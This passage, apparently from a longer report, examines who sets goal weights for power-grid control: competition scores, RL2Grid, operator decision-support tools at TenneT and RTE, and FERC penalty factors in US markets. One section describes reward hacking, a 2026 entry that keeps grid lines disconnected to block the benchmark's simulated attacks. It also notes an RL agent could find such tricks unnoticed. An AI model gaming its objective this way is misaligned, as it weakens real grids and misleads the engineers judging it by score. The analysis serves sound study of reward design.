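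The organisers see such agents as assistants to human operators, so in 2021 they asked for an agent that would warn an operator before it failed. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, describe the new score:

score = 0.3 × alarm score + 0.7 × operating score

The organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units per day up to a maximum of three. An agent that raised three false alarms in a row would have none left to warn the operator of a real problem.

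An alarm counted if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, and 35 minutes was ideal. The agent also had to name one of three regions, and lost a third of the points if it named the wrong one. An agent got 100 points for alarms if it never failed and −200 if it failed without a valid alarm.

Alarms could affect the score more than their weight of 0.3, against 0.7 for operations, would suggest. When an agent failed, giving a perfect alarm instead of none added 0.3 × 300 = 90 points. Completing the scenario instead of doing nothing added only 0.7 × 80 = 56 points to the operating part of the score. An engineer who agreed to "30 per cent for alarms" could easily have missed this, because a component's effect on the score depends on its range as well as its weight.

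The published formula also doesn't match the published results. Under the formula, points fall in proportion to the distance from 35 minutes, so an alarm 45 minutes ahead that names the wrong region should earn 40. Marot and colleagues report 56 for such alarms. All nine of their scores for valid alarms fit a version with the distance squared. The mismatch is probably a slip in the write-up and changes little, but an entrant who trained an agent on the published formula would have optimised for a slightly different score from the one the organisers used.

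The winner scored 57.45 overall, from 59.80 for operations and 51.94 for alarms. The runner-up scored 54.69 for operations but only 31.17 for alarms. Each agent completed 16 of the 24 scenarios and failed eight. The winner gave a valid warning in five of its failures and the runner-up in four. The organisers concluded that the agents could not yet be considered trustworthy enough.

They also tested a simple rule of their own, which raised an alarm whenever one line was out and another was overloaded. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios when paired with an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 when paired with a capable agent. The capable agent often fixed the problem itself, which wasted the alarm, so warnings became harder to time as the agent improved.

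The attention budget depends on how many alarms a person can take seriously in a day. Neither the power engineers nor the programmers clearly know this, because it is a fact about people and they can't work it out from the grid or the algorithm. The organisers did say they might adjust the 35 minutes in later editions.

### RL2Grid: the benchmark fixes the reward too

Because every L2RPN team used its own reward and its own list of actions, it was hard to tell which learning method was best. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, took both choices away from the user. Their benchmark, designed with staff of RTE, 50Hertz and the British operator National Grid ESO, has one common reward,

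R = α × survival + β × line loading + η × cost

where β now has a different meaning from the one in the 2020 score. They also ran simulations for 72 hours to rank the switching actions by how long the grid survived after each. The easiest level offers the best 50, and the hardest offers over 73,000 on the largest grids. A practitioner who uses RL2Grid as it comes decides only how to learn.

The results suggest that operators' habits are useful in training. One added rule makes the agent wait while every line is below 95 per cent of its limit. Another restores the grid's original layout in quiet periods, as operators prefer to do. PPO, a standard algorithm, kept a 14-node grid running for 74 per cent of a month by itself and 99 per cent with the waiting rule. On the hardest of the four grids tested, which has 118 nodes, PPO went from 4 per cent to 28 per cent with the layout rule, or from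 about one day to eight, which is still far from good enough.

Adding explicit limits on overloads and lost supply worked much less well. Although the team used a training method meant for such limits, the agent learned poorly even on the small grid and overloaded lines more severely than agents trained without the limits. An engineer would reasonably expect a safety constraint to have the opposite effect. The limits probably made the task too hard for the agent to learn much, as Marchesini and colleagues suggest.

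They also acknowledge where the simulator departs from practice. Real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, whereas Grid2Op lets a line overload and then disconnects it. Operators also can't connect every piece of equipment to every busbar (the conductors inside a substation where lines meet), and the (N-1) criterion covers far more than the lines an opponent picks. An agent could score well on the benchmark while relying on switching that a real substation doesn't allow.

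### A loophole in the 2026 edition

The score in the 2026 edition, called AI4RealNet, is 0.8 times an operating score plus 0.2 times a score for using the available renewable energy. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries, which completed 189 of 208 test scenarios on a 118-node grid and scored 64.39.

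Their controller involves no training. It proposes candidate actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and picks the one with the lowest cost. Its weights are therefore in plain view, and anyone can change them without retraining. Part of its cost formula resembles the conventional reward in the five-node study, which squared the spare capacity on each line and so could rank an overload above a safe state. Krame Kadurha and colleagues add a penalty of λ times the square of any overload. Take the earlier case, with one line at 110 per cent and another at 70, against two lines at 90. The costs are

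−0.09 + 0.01λ for the overload, and −0.02 for the safe state,

so any λ above 7 puts them in the right order. The team uses a λ far above 1.

The entrants also chose weights for trade-offs that the competition's score leaves open. Before a scheduled line outage, the controller checks whether the remaining lines could carry the load. If redispatch and batteries can't solve the problem, the program may either turn down wind and solar power or relax the limit for the outage. The weights penalize relaxing the limit less. This may be reasonable in a competition that awards points for renewable energy, and the controller has other rules for preparing for outages. Still, a control-room engineer might well want the opposite ranking.

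Their boldest idea is to prevent the opponent's attacks. Under the rules, the opponent attacks a region only if all the lines it may target there are in service. The controller therefore deliberately keeps one of these lines disconnected in each region while the grid is lightly loaded, which stops the attacks there.

This would weaken a real grid, because a storm can strike whether or not a nearby line is already out, and keeping a healthy line disconnected leaves the operator with less capacity when it does. The organisers had written in 2021 that they did not want agents to predict the opponent and adapt to it specifically. Krame Kadurha and colleagues state clearly that the trick depends on the benchmark's rule, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning might find the same trick without its designers noticing anything except a higher score.

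Exploits of this kind are known as reward hacking. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) treats them as a reminder that designers must specify how an agent should reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself. The organisers had specified the outcome in great detail but hadn't ruled out this way of reaching it, presumably because no grid engineer would think of disconnecting a line to prevent a lightning strike.

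### How practitioners arrive at a reward

If practitioners are to choose the weights, their method matters, and the best evidence about it comes from self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on reinforcement learning for driving and asked the researchers behind them how they had designed their rewards. They received answers about eight papers, all of which had used trial and error. The designers wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at how it drove, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied.

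Only one of the ten papers fully specified the learning problem, including the reward function and the conditions that end an episode. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to write to the authors. Neither a reader nor a regulator could have checked from those nine papers what the car had learned to pursue.

The eight papers are a small sample from another field, but Knox and colleagues suspect the practice is common elsewhere. Booth, Knox and colleagues followed up in 2023 with a user study, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, whose subtitle names two faults, overfitting and invalid task specifications. A reward is overfitted when its designer has tuned it so closely to one learning algorithm that another algorithm does badly with it. A specification is invalid when the behaviour that earns the most reward isn't the behaviour the designer wanted. For example, if a reward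 included a bonus for every line reconnected, an agent could learn to disconnect lines just to reconnect them.

Grid experts can also get a reward wrong. *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021), which describes an early L2RPN simulator, considers a reward that counts overloaded lines. The count is the same whether a line is slightly or far over its limit, and it jumps when a line crosses that limit. The designers replaced it with a measure of how heavily each line is used. In this case, knowledge of power lines and knowledge of learning both supported the change, since an engineer cares about the size of an overload and an algorithm learns more easily from a smooth signal.

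One remedy lets an expert check a reward without reading code. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between courses of behaviour. In a simple version, an engineer would compare four simulated weeks two at a time, choosing the better week in each of the six pairs. If the reward ranks five pairs the same way, the team would examine the sixth. Perhaps the engineer preferred the week with fewer switching operations, and the reward has no term for switching.

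The obvious next step is to learn the reward from such comparisons, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) moves from tuning rewards to learning them.

The proposal includes a warning that the measure can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. The measure is also limited because the engineer judges only the weeks they are shown. If none of those weeks includes an agent that disconnects lines to ward off attacks, the reward could match every answer the engineer gives and still permit that behavior.

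### Foreseeing behaviour and judging it

The argument for letting practitioners set the reward weights is that only they can foresee what behaviour a weight will produce. The competitions give this some support. The survival reward and the failure of explicit constraints in RL2Grid would probably both surprise a power engineer, and someone who regularly trains agents is more likely to have seen similar results.

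The driving researchers did not foresee what their weights would do, though. They trained an agent, watched it, and tried again. Practitioners know how to run this loop and interpret its failures, which is valuable but doesn't tell them when to stop. The loop ends when someone judges the behaviour satisfactory, and in the driving papers the practitioner made that judgement. For a grid, a practitioner may be satisfied with an agent that no operator would agree to use.

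The argument for the experts is that only they know which behaviour is acceptable. Baidu's victory doesn't contradict this. Its team knew nothing about grids and beat teams that did, but the organisers had already built knowledge of grids into the simulator, the permitted actions and the score, so the team only had to work out how to score well.

A more serious problem for this argument is that experts can't write down everything they would reject. They recognise the line-disconnecting trick as unacceptable once they see it, but the rules had not excluded it. Experts can also be too cautious. Baidu's agent made moves that the organisers called seemingly super-human, and an engineer listing sensible actions in advance might have left them out.

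Practitioners know how to turn a goal into a working agent, and experts contribute most once they can watch that agent and object to its behaviour. L2RPN uses the experts mainly at the start, to write the score. In 2020 the organisers studied how the top three agents behaved and noted that operators might prefer the winner's moderate sequences of switching, but this came after the ranking and didn't affect it. A system operator buying a real controller could instead let its engineers reject an agent whose behaviour they dislike, whatever its score.

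This would still not cover the entrants' private choices, such as the action list and how they rank security against wind power. A system operator could ask for these in writing before testing starts. The organisers already require prize-winners to publish their code, so the request isn't outlandish, although a commercial vendor may resist it.

### Language models that write the reward

The division between practitioners and experts assumes that turning a goal into code takes a specialist, an assumption that language models are weakening. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites several tools that write reward functions automatically, including RF-Agent, in which a language agent searches through candidate rewards, and REvolve, which evolves them using human feedback. Such a tool generally writes a formula, trains an agent on it, and revises the formula based on the result,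 which automates the trial and error that the driving researchers did by hand.

If these tools work for grids, a power engineer could describe a goal in ordinary language, watch the resulting agents, and give feedback until one behaves acceptably. The engineer would then make the judgments that AI practitioners used to make, which is an improvement. But the request "avoid overloads without wasting wind power" contains no numbers, so the language model has to decide how much each aim counts. An engineer who approves an agent without reading the reward code is accepting a trade-off that the model chose.

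Language models are also starting to be used for the grid studies that surround a controller. In *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026), Meng, Liu and colleagues at the research institute of China Southern Power Grid review systems that collect evidence from documents, draft models, write scripts and run simulations. They propose that experts keep authority over critical assumptions, safety boundaries and final conclusions, and that the software should not make decisions about operating the grid.

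Their main worry is code that runs without errors but solves the wrong problem. Suppose an engineer asks for the cheapest plan that keeps the grid secure, and the generated program leaves out the requirement to survive the loss of a line. The program will return a plan cheaper than the correct one, so nothing will look wrong. Meng and colleagues add that stating a physical requirement in a prompt does not replace checking the numbers. An experienced practitioner might have noticed the missing constraint while writing the program. If no practitioner writes it, someone has to check for missing constraints deliberately.

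The practitioner's job therefore shifts from writing rewards to testing them, for instance by looking for loopholes like the one in the 2026 attack rule. The expert takes on more of the specification, and more of the blame if it is vague. Meng and colleagues want a record of who authorised each step, and of the failed runs and rejected assumptions. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) similarly call for logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and for clear boundaries of responsibility. If a tool tries two hundred reward functions overnight, the record would have to show which one trained the controller now in use, and which engineer looked at that function's weights before approving it.

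## Control-room assistants at TenneT and RTE: operators choose among options

In the competitions, the organisers fixed the trade-off between cost and blackouts before any agent ran. Designers can instead let a control-room operator decide the trade-off when the grid is about to be in trouble. Their software finds several good plans, each balancing the goals differently, and the operator picks one.

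RTE and the Dutch system operator TenneT are developing an assistant of this kind in AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. TenneT has also built its own tool, GridOptions. A design student at Delft University of Technology has worked with TenneT's operators on a possible successor.

### How far each project has got

Only GridOptions has reached a control room. It uses the next day's forecast to list ways to reconfigure substations so that fewer lines overload. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues call it a "first minimal viable product" in *GridOptions Tool*. That version covered nine substations in one part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid and checked a list of plans against the forecast for every business day. In 2025 its users were TenneT's eight senior operators. A TenneT paper from April 2026 still describes the tool as deployed, but neither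 paper reports how often operators carry out a plan they found with it.

TenneT calls GridOptions AI-based, but the published version contains no trained model. It calculates the power flows for a very large number of grid layouts and searches the results, so engineers can change a goal weight without retraining. Designers could use the same kind of display with trained agents, but offering five options might then mean training five agents, one for each set of weights, as in the five-node study.

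The AI4REALNET assistant is a prototype that runs in simulation. RTE and TenneT staff helped define its use case in a workshop with railway and air traffic organisations. Mussi and colleagues describe an assistant that would recommend ways to manage congestion in real time and learn from the operator's feedback. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the EU's summary of the project up to September 2025, lists simulators, an operator interface and a test plan with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, but reports no use in a control room.

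The project's power grid software is now called AINETUS. Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) show that it consists of the interface, the Grid2Op simulator from the competitions, several trained agents and an alarm function. LF Energy, which hosts open-source software for the energy sector, lists congestion support as its main current use. Anyone can now obtain the software, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, but that doesn't mean a system operator uses it to run its grid.

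The Delft work is still a concept, described in a master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), and a paper, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026). The paper proposes ways for operators and software to work together and sketches an interface based on GridOptions.

### Options that no other option beats

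Suppose an assistant finds four plans for tomorrow evening. The operator cares about how many switching operations each plan requires and how heavily the worst-affected line would be loaded, as a percentage of its limit, if any single element failed.

| Plan | Worst loading after one failure | Switching operations |
|---|---|---|
| A (change nothing) | 120% | 0 |
| B | 98% | 2 |
| C | 70% | 4 |
| D | 101% | 3 |

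Plan D is worse than B on both goals, so there is no reason to choose it. The other three form a Pareto set, which contains every option that no other option beats on one goal without doing worse on another. An operator who expects a storm might choose C, while one whose field crew is busy might prefer B.

A weighted sum can't replace this set, even if someone tries every possible weight. Let each switching operation count as much as k percentage points of loading. The totals are then

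A: 120

B: 98 + 2k

C: 70 + 4k

B has a lower total than A only if k is below 11, and a lower total than C only if k is above 14, so the formula never picks B. It picks C when k is below 12.5 and A when k is above that. Yet B needs the fewest operations of all the plans that keep every line within its limit, and many operators would want to know about it.

GridOptions could have this problem because it draws many random sets of weights and searches for the plan with the lowest total under each. It also keeps several runners-up for each set, which would include B here (at k = 5, B comes second after C), but this doesn't guarantee that it will find every worthwhile plan.

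In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) computed a complete set of options for one badly congested day on part of TenneT's grid. They used four goals: the worst loading after one failure, the number of splits inside substations, the number of layout changes, and the hours spent away from the standard layout. Treating consecutive hours with the same layout as one block let them go through, in under three minutes, all the combinations within fixed caps on splits and changes. They first had to calculate the power flows for every layout, which takes much longer.

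The result was 83 plans with different trade-offs. The lowest loading was about 80 per cent, which took three splits and five changes of layout. Every plan that avoided overloads kept the grid out of its standard layout all day, so an operator who prefers that layout would have had to give it up. The flow calculations were simplified, so a plan that looks safe could still break a voltage limit.

### One congestion episode

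Koster and colleagues describe a design scenario in which an operator and an assistant deal with a sudden failure. The clock times here are invented.

At 17:00 an element of the grid fails and a neighbouring line overloads. The assistant raises an alarm. Unless the current falls, protection equipment will disconnect the line at 17:20. The deadline for choosing a remedy depends on how long it takes to carry out. If switching takes five minutes, the operator can decide as late as 17:15, but if a power station takes fifteen minutes to change its output, the operator must order redispatch by 17:05.

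The operator sees that the overload needs immediate action and looks at the plans already prepared for the loss of one element. Conditions may have changed since they were prepared, so the operator wants a quick check with the latest data on whether the grid could also survive a second failure. At 17:03 the operator limits this search to five minutes and one region of the grid. Both limits make the search faster, but the regional limit excludes any plan that relies on a substation outside the region.

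The assistant searches until 17:08 and displays the results with their trade-offs. The operator compares them, chooses a plan that relieves the overload and would survive a second failure, and gives the order at 17:12, three minutes before the deadline for deciding on switching.

However, the last time to decide on redispatch passed at 17:05, while the search was still running. An operator who wanted to use redispatch would have had to order it before seeing the options. Choosing to wait for a full comparison therefore favours remedies that take effect quickly. Showing the last time to decide beside each option would at least make this effect visible to operators.

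Work with GridOptions is less hurried because operators use it the evening before and can wait about an hour for results. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded operators at work and broke the process into 20 steps. The operator opens the tool, picks the forecast data, and looks at the default plan, in which every substation keeps its standard layout. If some hours are congested, the operator checks which lines are overloaded and by how much, then adds alternative plans to the table. The operator then picks the best plan, goes through its detailed flows, and opens a drawing of the substation to see which switches to move.

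None of the 20 steps lets the operator set a constraint and ask for a new search, which the Delft proposal would add. During the day, for example, an operator could fix the layout of one substation, ask for the best plan around it, then do the same for a second. If the forecasts for tomorrow disagree, the operator could test each plan against the other forecast, then wait before committing to either.

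### How operators took part in the design

TenneT involved its operators throughout the development of GridOptions. The operators asked for several display features, such as a warning when a switch cannot be operated remotely. The developers also compared the tool's plans with those operators already used. This fits an earlier proposal by Viebahn (2022) to make AI development part of a system operator's own business practice.

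The Delft team held two sessions in TenneT's control room, in which senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud. The team found that decisions depend heavily on how much time is left and how uncertain the forecast is, so it designed a different way of working for each of three horizons: real time, the same day and the day ahead.

*Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method. The team, which included TenneT staff, showed operators a proposed grid layout and asked whether they would switch to it, and if not, why. It then turned their answers into constraints, for instance on voltage and on coordination with neighbouring grids. This avoids a problem from the competitions, where experts could recognise an unacceptable action when they saw it but hadn't ruled it out in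 advance.

In the user test of GridOptions, all eight senior operators worked through 11 small tasks and filled in a questionnaire about trust. Nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them.

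Three of the eight then did broader tasks. They rated the tool's usability at 92 and their workload at zero. Viebahn and colleagues had picked two of the three for doing especially well in the first part, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't affect the results. That is a reasonable way to test the interface, but it probably makes the tool look easier than most users would find it. A workload of zero also suggests that the tasks were not very demanding.

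### The argument for choosing in operation

The papers don't set out a full argument for leaving the trade-off to the operator, but readers can put one together from them. Viebahn and colleagues leave the final choice to operators partly because operators may have information that wasn't available when the computer made its calculations. A field crew might be stuck in traffic, or a colleague might have phoned about a noisy transformer. Such events can change the best balance between loading and switching within an hour, and no designer could have put them into a formula years before.

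Operators are also already accountable for the action taken. When they see the alternatives and pick one, they answer for their own choice rather than for weights a designer set. Operators who compare plans every evening stay in practice, unlike the former operators in the microgrid study.

The argument works best for the kind of choice GridOptions offers. Its plans differ in line loading and in how much switching they require, and operators are experts in both. None of the plans deliberately disconnects a customer.

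Letting operators choose works less well when the choice puts a price on an outage. In the earlier example of the undelivered megawatt-hour, an operator who picks the safer but more expensive action A values that megawatt-hour at 1,500 euros or more, and one who picks B values it at 1,500 or less. If two operators chose differently on two identical nights, the same outage would be valued differently for the public, possibly without either operator having thought about the number. No one can work out what that number should be just from knowing the situation in the control room.

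### Goals and plans the operator doesn't see

Operators can choose only among the plans GridOptions shows them, and the tool compares those plans only on five goals its designers chose: line loading with everything in service, line loading after a failure, the number of times the layout changes, the number of splits in substations, and the amount of switching needed to get from one layout to the next. An operator who cares about something else has to work it out without the tool's help.

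Groeneveld and colleagues acknowledge that their four goals leave things out. One is the probability that demand goes unmet, so an operator couldn't tell from the display whether a fall in loading from 90 to 80 per cent makes a blackout much less likely or hardly changes the risk. Another is the amount of switching between one layout and the next, which GridOptions does include. TenneT wants this goal, but the new algorithm can't handle it, because switching depends on pairs of layouts and the algorithm scores each block of hours separately. If TenneT adopted the algorithm as it is, operators could no longer compare options on this goal, because of a mathematical limitation unrelated to running a grid.

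GridOptions also discards most of the plans it could show. It rules out layouts with more than three splits, keeps layouts that stay within limits, and favours those that can remain in place for many hours. It then groups the resulting plans by the substations they use. From each group it takes the best plan on each goal, a few plans with the fewest changes, and the plan with the best average across the goals. This leaves about 20 to 30 plans a day.

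That average is a weighted sum with equal weights. Averaging a loading percentage with a number of switches also requires putting them on a common scale, and the choice of scale works like another set of weights. The designers therefore still use goal weights, but to decide which plans reach the operator rather than which plan the grid follows, so the weights matter less than they would in an automatic controller but are harder to notice.

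Operators had even less choice in the tool's first deployment. Calculating new plans every day took too long, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans each evening before they could safely use them. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist, which the developers planned to update about once a month after going through new plans with the operators. This seems sensible because operators need to understand the plans they use, but a list drawn up weeks earlier may not include the best plan for an unusual day.

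A poor search can mislead operators as well as leave them with fewer options. Groeneveld and colleagues compared their complete set with the results of an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of plans by recombining and altering them. After 30 minutes, the algorithm's best version had found 9 of the 83 trade-offs and no plan that kept every line within its limit, although such plans existed and some needed only one layout change. An operator who saw only those results would have concluded that switching couldn't solve the problem, and might have paid for redispatch instead. GridOptions was not part of this comparison, so it may do better.

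Even a complete set has to be cut down. The 83 trade-offs represented about 164 million plans, or roughly two million each. Plans with equal scores can use different substations, and an operator may have good reasons to avoid a particular substation. GridOptions therefore shows plans that use different substations, which is probably more useful than a longer list of scores.

The operators have some influence over all this through the monthly review and their work with the developers. So in practice designers and operators decide together which plans are worth showing, and the operator on shift makes the final choice alone.

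### Short deadlines and reliance on the first suggestion

Choosing among options takes time, which operators often lack. Koster reports that forecasts often don't match real conditions, so operators have to search several separate systems for a remedy, and that time pressure makes them accept worse outcomes. The Delft design therefore has operators explore families of plans for the day ahead, but in real time it aims to give them a single plan they can adopt at once.

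So the operator's options narrow as the forecast becomes more reliable and the operator learns more about the situation. This weakens the argument that operators should choose because of what they know, but does not defeat it, because an operator who prepared several plans the day before can still choose among them when the alarm comes.

An operator in a hurry may also take the first plan on the list. Viebahn and colleagues claim that GridOptions reduces this risk because it gives evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues make the same claim in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. The idea is plausible, since a person who has to compare plans must look at more than one. But someone still decides which plan appears at the top, and a tired operator looking at a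 table of 25 plans could treat the first as the recommendation and give the other 24 little attention.

The user test can't settle the matter, because it included no situation in which the tool offered a poor plan. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that stress or a high workload might have changed the results. Operators sometimes skipped the substation drawings at the end because they already knew which switches to move. This is probably harmless with a fixed shortlist of familiar plans, but it could let an error through if the tool later offers new plans every day.

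A better test would include a few plans with hidden faults, such as one that looks excellent in the overview table but depends on a switch that is out of service. The researchers would count how many operators noticed, first with an hour to decide and then with five minutes. With only eight users, they would have to repeat the test over many evenings, but it would show whether operators are choosing a plan or just confirming one.

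### Stated preferences in Chaput's simulator

The computer scientist Rémy Chaput takes another approach in a simulated smart grid, where learning agents manage energy use and their values can conflict. A person settles such a conflict by stating preferences, which the agent applies again in similar situations. The person therefore chooses for a type of situation, whereas a TenneT operator chooses a plan for a single day.

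Such preferences would help when operators have only minutes to decide, and other people could examine them beforehand. But it is hard to decide which situations count as similar. An operator who prefers less switching over lower loading on a mild May evening might be alarmed if the assistant applied that preference during a November storm.

AI4REALNET could end up somewhere between the two approaches. Its assistant is supposed to learn from operators' feedback, and CORDIS lists an agent that takes preferences into account among the project's results. Suppose operators spend a winter choosing plans with little switching because two field engineers are on sick leave. An assistant that learns from those choices may keep favouring such plans after the engineers return, although nobody decided that it should. If operators recorded a reason with each choice, the developers could leave that winter's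 choices out of the training data.

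## FERC Order No. 844: penalty weights published in tariffs

At TenneT, the balance between line loading and switching can change with the operator on shift. Electricity markets in the United States settle a related trade-off in advance by setting a price in dollars. This price caps what a market operator's software will spend to keep a power line within its limit. If staying within the limit would cost more, the software lets the flow exceed it. FERC Order No. 844, a federal rule issued in April 2018, requires market operators to publish this price.

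Order No. 844 is a rule issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity sales and transmission between states. The order applies to six organisations that each run a regional grid and its electricity market. One of them, PJM, operates in thirteen states and the District of Columbia.

The grid operators' software uses conventional optimisation, not a trained AI model. Engineers write a formula, and an algorithm finds the mix of power stations with the lowest total. The case is relevant here because the formula contains a goal weight that has gone through a public procedure.

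### The penalty in the formula

For each five-minute interval, the software looks for the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line. With a single line and most details left out, the problem is

minimise (cost of generation) + P × s

subject to: flow on the line ≤ limit + s, and s ≥ 0

Here s is the number of megawatts by which the flow exceeds the limit, and P, officially called the transmission constraint penalty factor, is the penalty per megawatt. The line would have a hard limit without s. Including s means the software can always find a solution, but it also means the software can exceed the limit when staying within it would cost more than the penalty.

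Take an invented case in which a line is 10 megawatts over its limit. The only power station that can help charges $600 per megawatt-hour more than the station whose output it would replace. Because of the grid's layout, only a quarter of the shifted power comes off the overloaded line. Relieving the line by one megawatt therefore takes a shift of four, which costs 4 × 600 = $2,400 for an hour. If P is $2,000, the software compares

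relieving the line: 10 × 2,400 = $24,000

accepting the excess: 10 × 2,000 = $20,000

and accepts the excess. If P were $3,000, the excess would cost $30,000 and the software would call on the station. The choice flips at $2,400, just as it flipped at V = 1,500 in the example of the undelivered megawatt-hour.

Grid operators must stay within reliability limits even when the software's solution exceeds them. They can start another power station outside the normal market process, or raise the penalty so that the software will use more expensive relief.

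According to FERC Order No. 844, *Uplift Cost Allocation and Transparency in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* (2018), market operators typically set the penalty high enough that the software rarely exceeds a limit, but low enough to avoid paying more for relief than exceeding the limit would be expected to cost. Keeping the penalty low enough requires estimating the harm an overload does, which is hard.

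### What FERC required, and why

Each market operator has a tariff, the document of rates and rules that it files with FERC. Order No. 844 requires the tariff to contain:

- every penalty value that the software uses, including separate values for separate purposes
- the circumstances, if any, in which the penalty can set market prices
- the procedure, if any, for changing the values temporarily, which must include notice to market participants "as soon as practicable"

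The same requirements apply whenever an operator later changes its values or practices. Before the order, PJM and the New England operator did not list their penalties in their tariffs. The other four operators did, but only MISO, the Midwestern operator, also described how it changed them temporarily. XO Energy, a trading company, complained that PJM did not announce or explain its changes, so traders could only infer them from the next day's price corrections.

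FERC's reasons were mostly financial. Penalties can greatly affect wholesale prices, and a company that doesn't know the penalties can't understand those prices, protect itself against them or argue for different penalties. FERC concluded that this secrecy made the resulting rates unjust and unreasonable, which is the legal test for changing them.

Nobody opposed the penalty requirement, and California's grid operator already listed its penalties in its tariff. The operator objected that the order's wider reporting duties were too burdensome. FERC disagreed but relaxed some of the duties, and it estimated the one-time cost of the whole order at $38,500 per operator.

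The main criticism was that the rule didn't go far enough. Potomac Economics, a firm that monitors several of these markets, wanted penalties to reflect how much each overload threatens reliability. It also wanted them to rise with the size of the excess, as they already did in MISO and New York. In the example above, suppose the penalty were $1,000 for each of the first five megawatts of excess and $3,000 for each of the next five. The penalty for ten megawatts would still total $20,000, but the software, which relieves none of the excess under the flat penalty, would now relieve five megawatts at $2,400 each and accept the other five, for a total of $17,000.

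FERC declined both requests because the rule only made existing practices transparent. An operator could therefore comply with Order No. 844 while using a poorly chosen penalty, as long as it published the number. FERC must still find the tariff itself just and reasonable under a separate test.

### The values PJM chose

PJM filed its penalties in November 2018, and FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2019) approved them, effective 1 February 2019. In the real-time market, the default penalty was $2,000 per megawatt-hour for lines inside PJM and $1,000 for lines whose congestion PJM manages jointly with a neighbour. In the day-ahead market, which sets the next day's schedule, the default penalty was $30,000.

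The day-ahead penalty is so high because PJM uses it only to get a workable schedule, never to set a price. The software would therefore schedule the $2,400 relief in the example a day ahead but would not buy it in real time.

PJM based the values on historical data and experience. It wanted them high enough that the software would consider every available power station before exceeding a limit. That is a sensible engineering aim, but it doesn't involve estimating what an overload might cost the public. The $2,000 default also applies to internal lines of every voltage (PJM, 2023), so an extra megawatt on a minor line counts as much as one on a main line.

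The filing also changed how the penalty affects prices. Until then, when the software couldn't relieve a line for less than the penalty, it raised the line's limit by the amount of the excess and recalculated. Suppose 10 megawatts of excess remained and the most expensive station in use relieved the line at $300 per megawatt. Raising the limit by 10 megawatts removed the overload from the calculation, so the price of congestion could be $300 or less. Under the new rule, it would be $2,000. PJM argued that the old prices understated the shortage and gave investors the wrong signal.

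P therefore serves two purposes. It determines when the software stops buying relief, and it can also set what electricity buyers pay.

PJM's independent market monitor, a company called Monitoring Analytics, supported the filing but raised three objections:

- **Notice.** The monitor wanted a deadline for announcing changed penalties. PJM intended to announce them by the next business day but didn't want to commit itself. FERC replied that its rule set no specific deadline.
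- **Raised limits.** PJM wanted to keep the old practice of raising limits for some lines shared with neighbours. The monitor called this inefficient. FERC allowed it because PJM's agreements with those neighbours provided for it, and because PJM expected to use it rarely.
- **The level of the penalty.** The monitor wanted the values to take account of other constraints, such as the penalty for running short of reserves. FERC didn't require this, but encouraged PJM to keep improving its method.

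The third objection concerns the weight itself. If running short of reserves has a penalty of $1,000 per megawatt and overloading a line has one of $2,000, the software will use up reserves to protect the line. Neither number means much without the other. Publishing the weights let an outsider raise this point, but FERC left the answer to PJM and its stakeholders. FERC (2020) later confirmed that PJM's provisions met the requirements of Order No. 844.

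PJM can temporarily raise or lower a penalty. It may raise one if more expensive stations could provide further relief. It may lower one if cheaper stations can provide enough relief, so that an expensive station that barely helps doesn't set the price.

In a public notice dated Friday, 9 June, PJM (2023) set the day-ahead penalty for one 230-kilovolt constraint at $2,000 from the following Monday until further notice. This was a fifteenth of the default that FERC had accepted in 2019. PJM's stated reason was difficulty reaching a valid day-ahead solution. The notice is probably sufficient for a trader, but it does not explain what made the constraint difficult, which an engineer would want to know.

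### A line upgrade in Virginia

The Northern Neck, a peninsula in Virginia, gets its power over three transmission lines. In January 2022, PJM took one of them out of service for an upgrade that it expected to last until December 2023. The other two lines became congested, and the penalty started to set prices. In a fourteen-day period after the outage began, the penalty set prices in 8 per cent of five-minute intervals, or about 27 hours in total, according to Judge Millett (2023) in *Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. The congestion price, which had typically been about $300, swung between almost nothing and $2,000.

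PJM asked FERC to suspend PJM's penalty there. In its filing of 31 January, PJM (2022) argued that the high prices had not attracted the extra generation or cuts in demand they were meant to encourage. The area had only one set of turbines that could help, and on winter mornings they weren't enough even at full output. Later in the day, solar power often brought the price back down. Nobody was likely to build a power station for a shortage that would end with the upgrade, and customers could do little to reduce their use.

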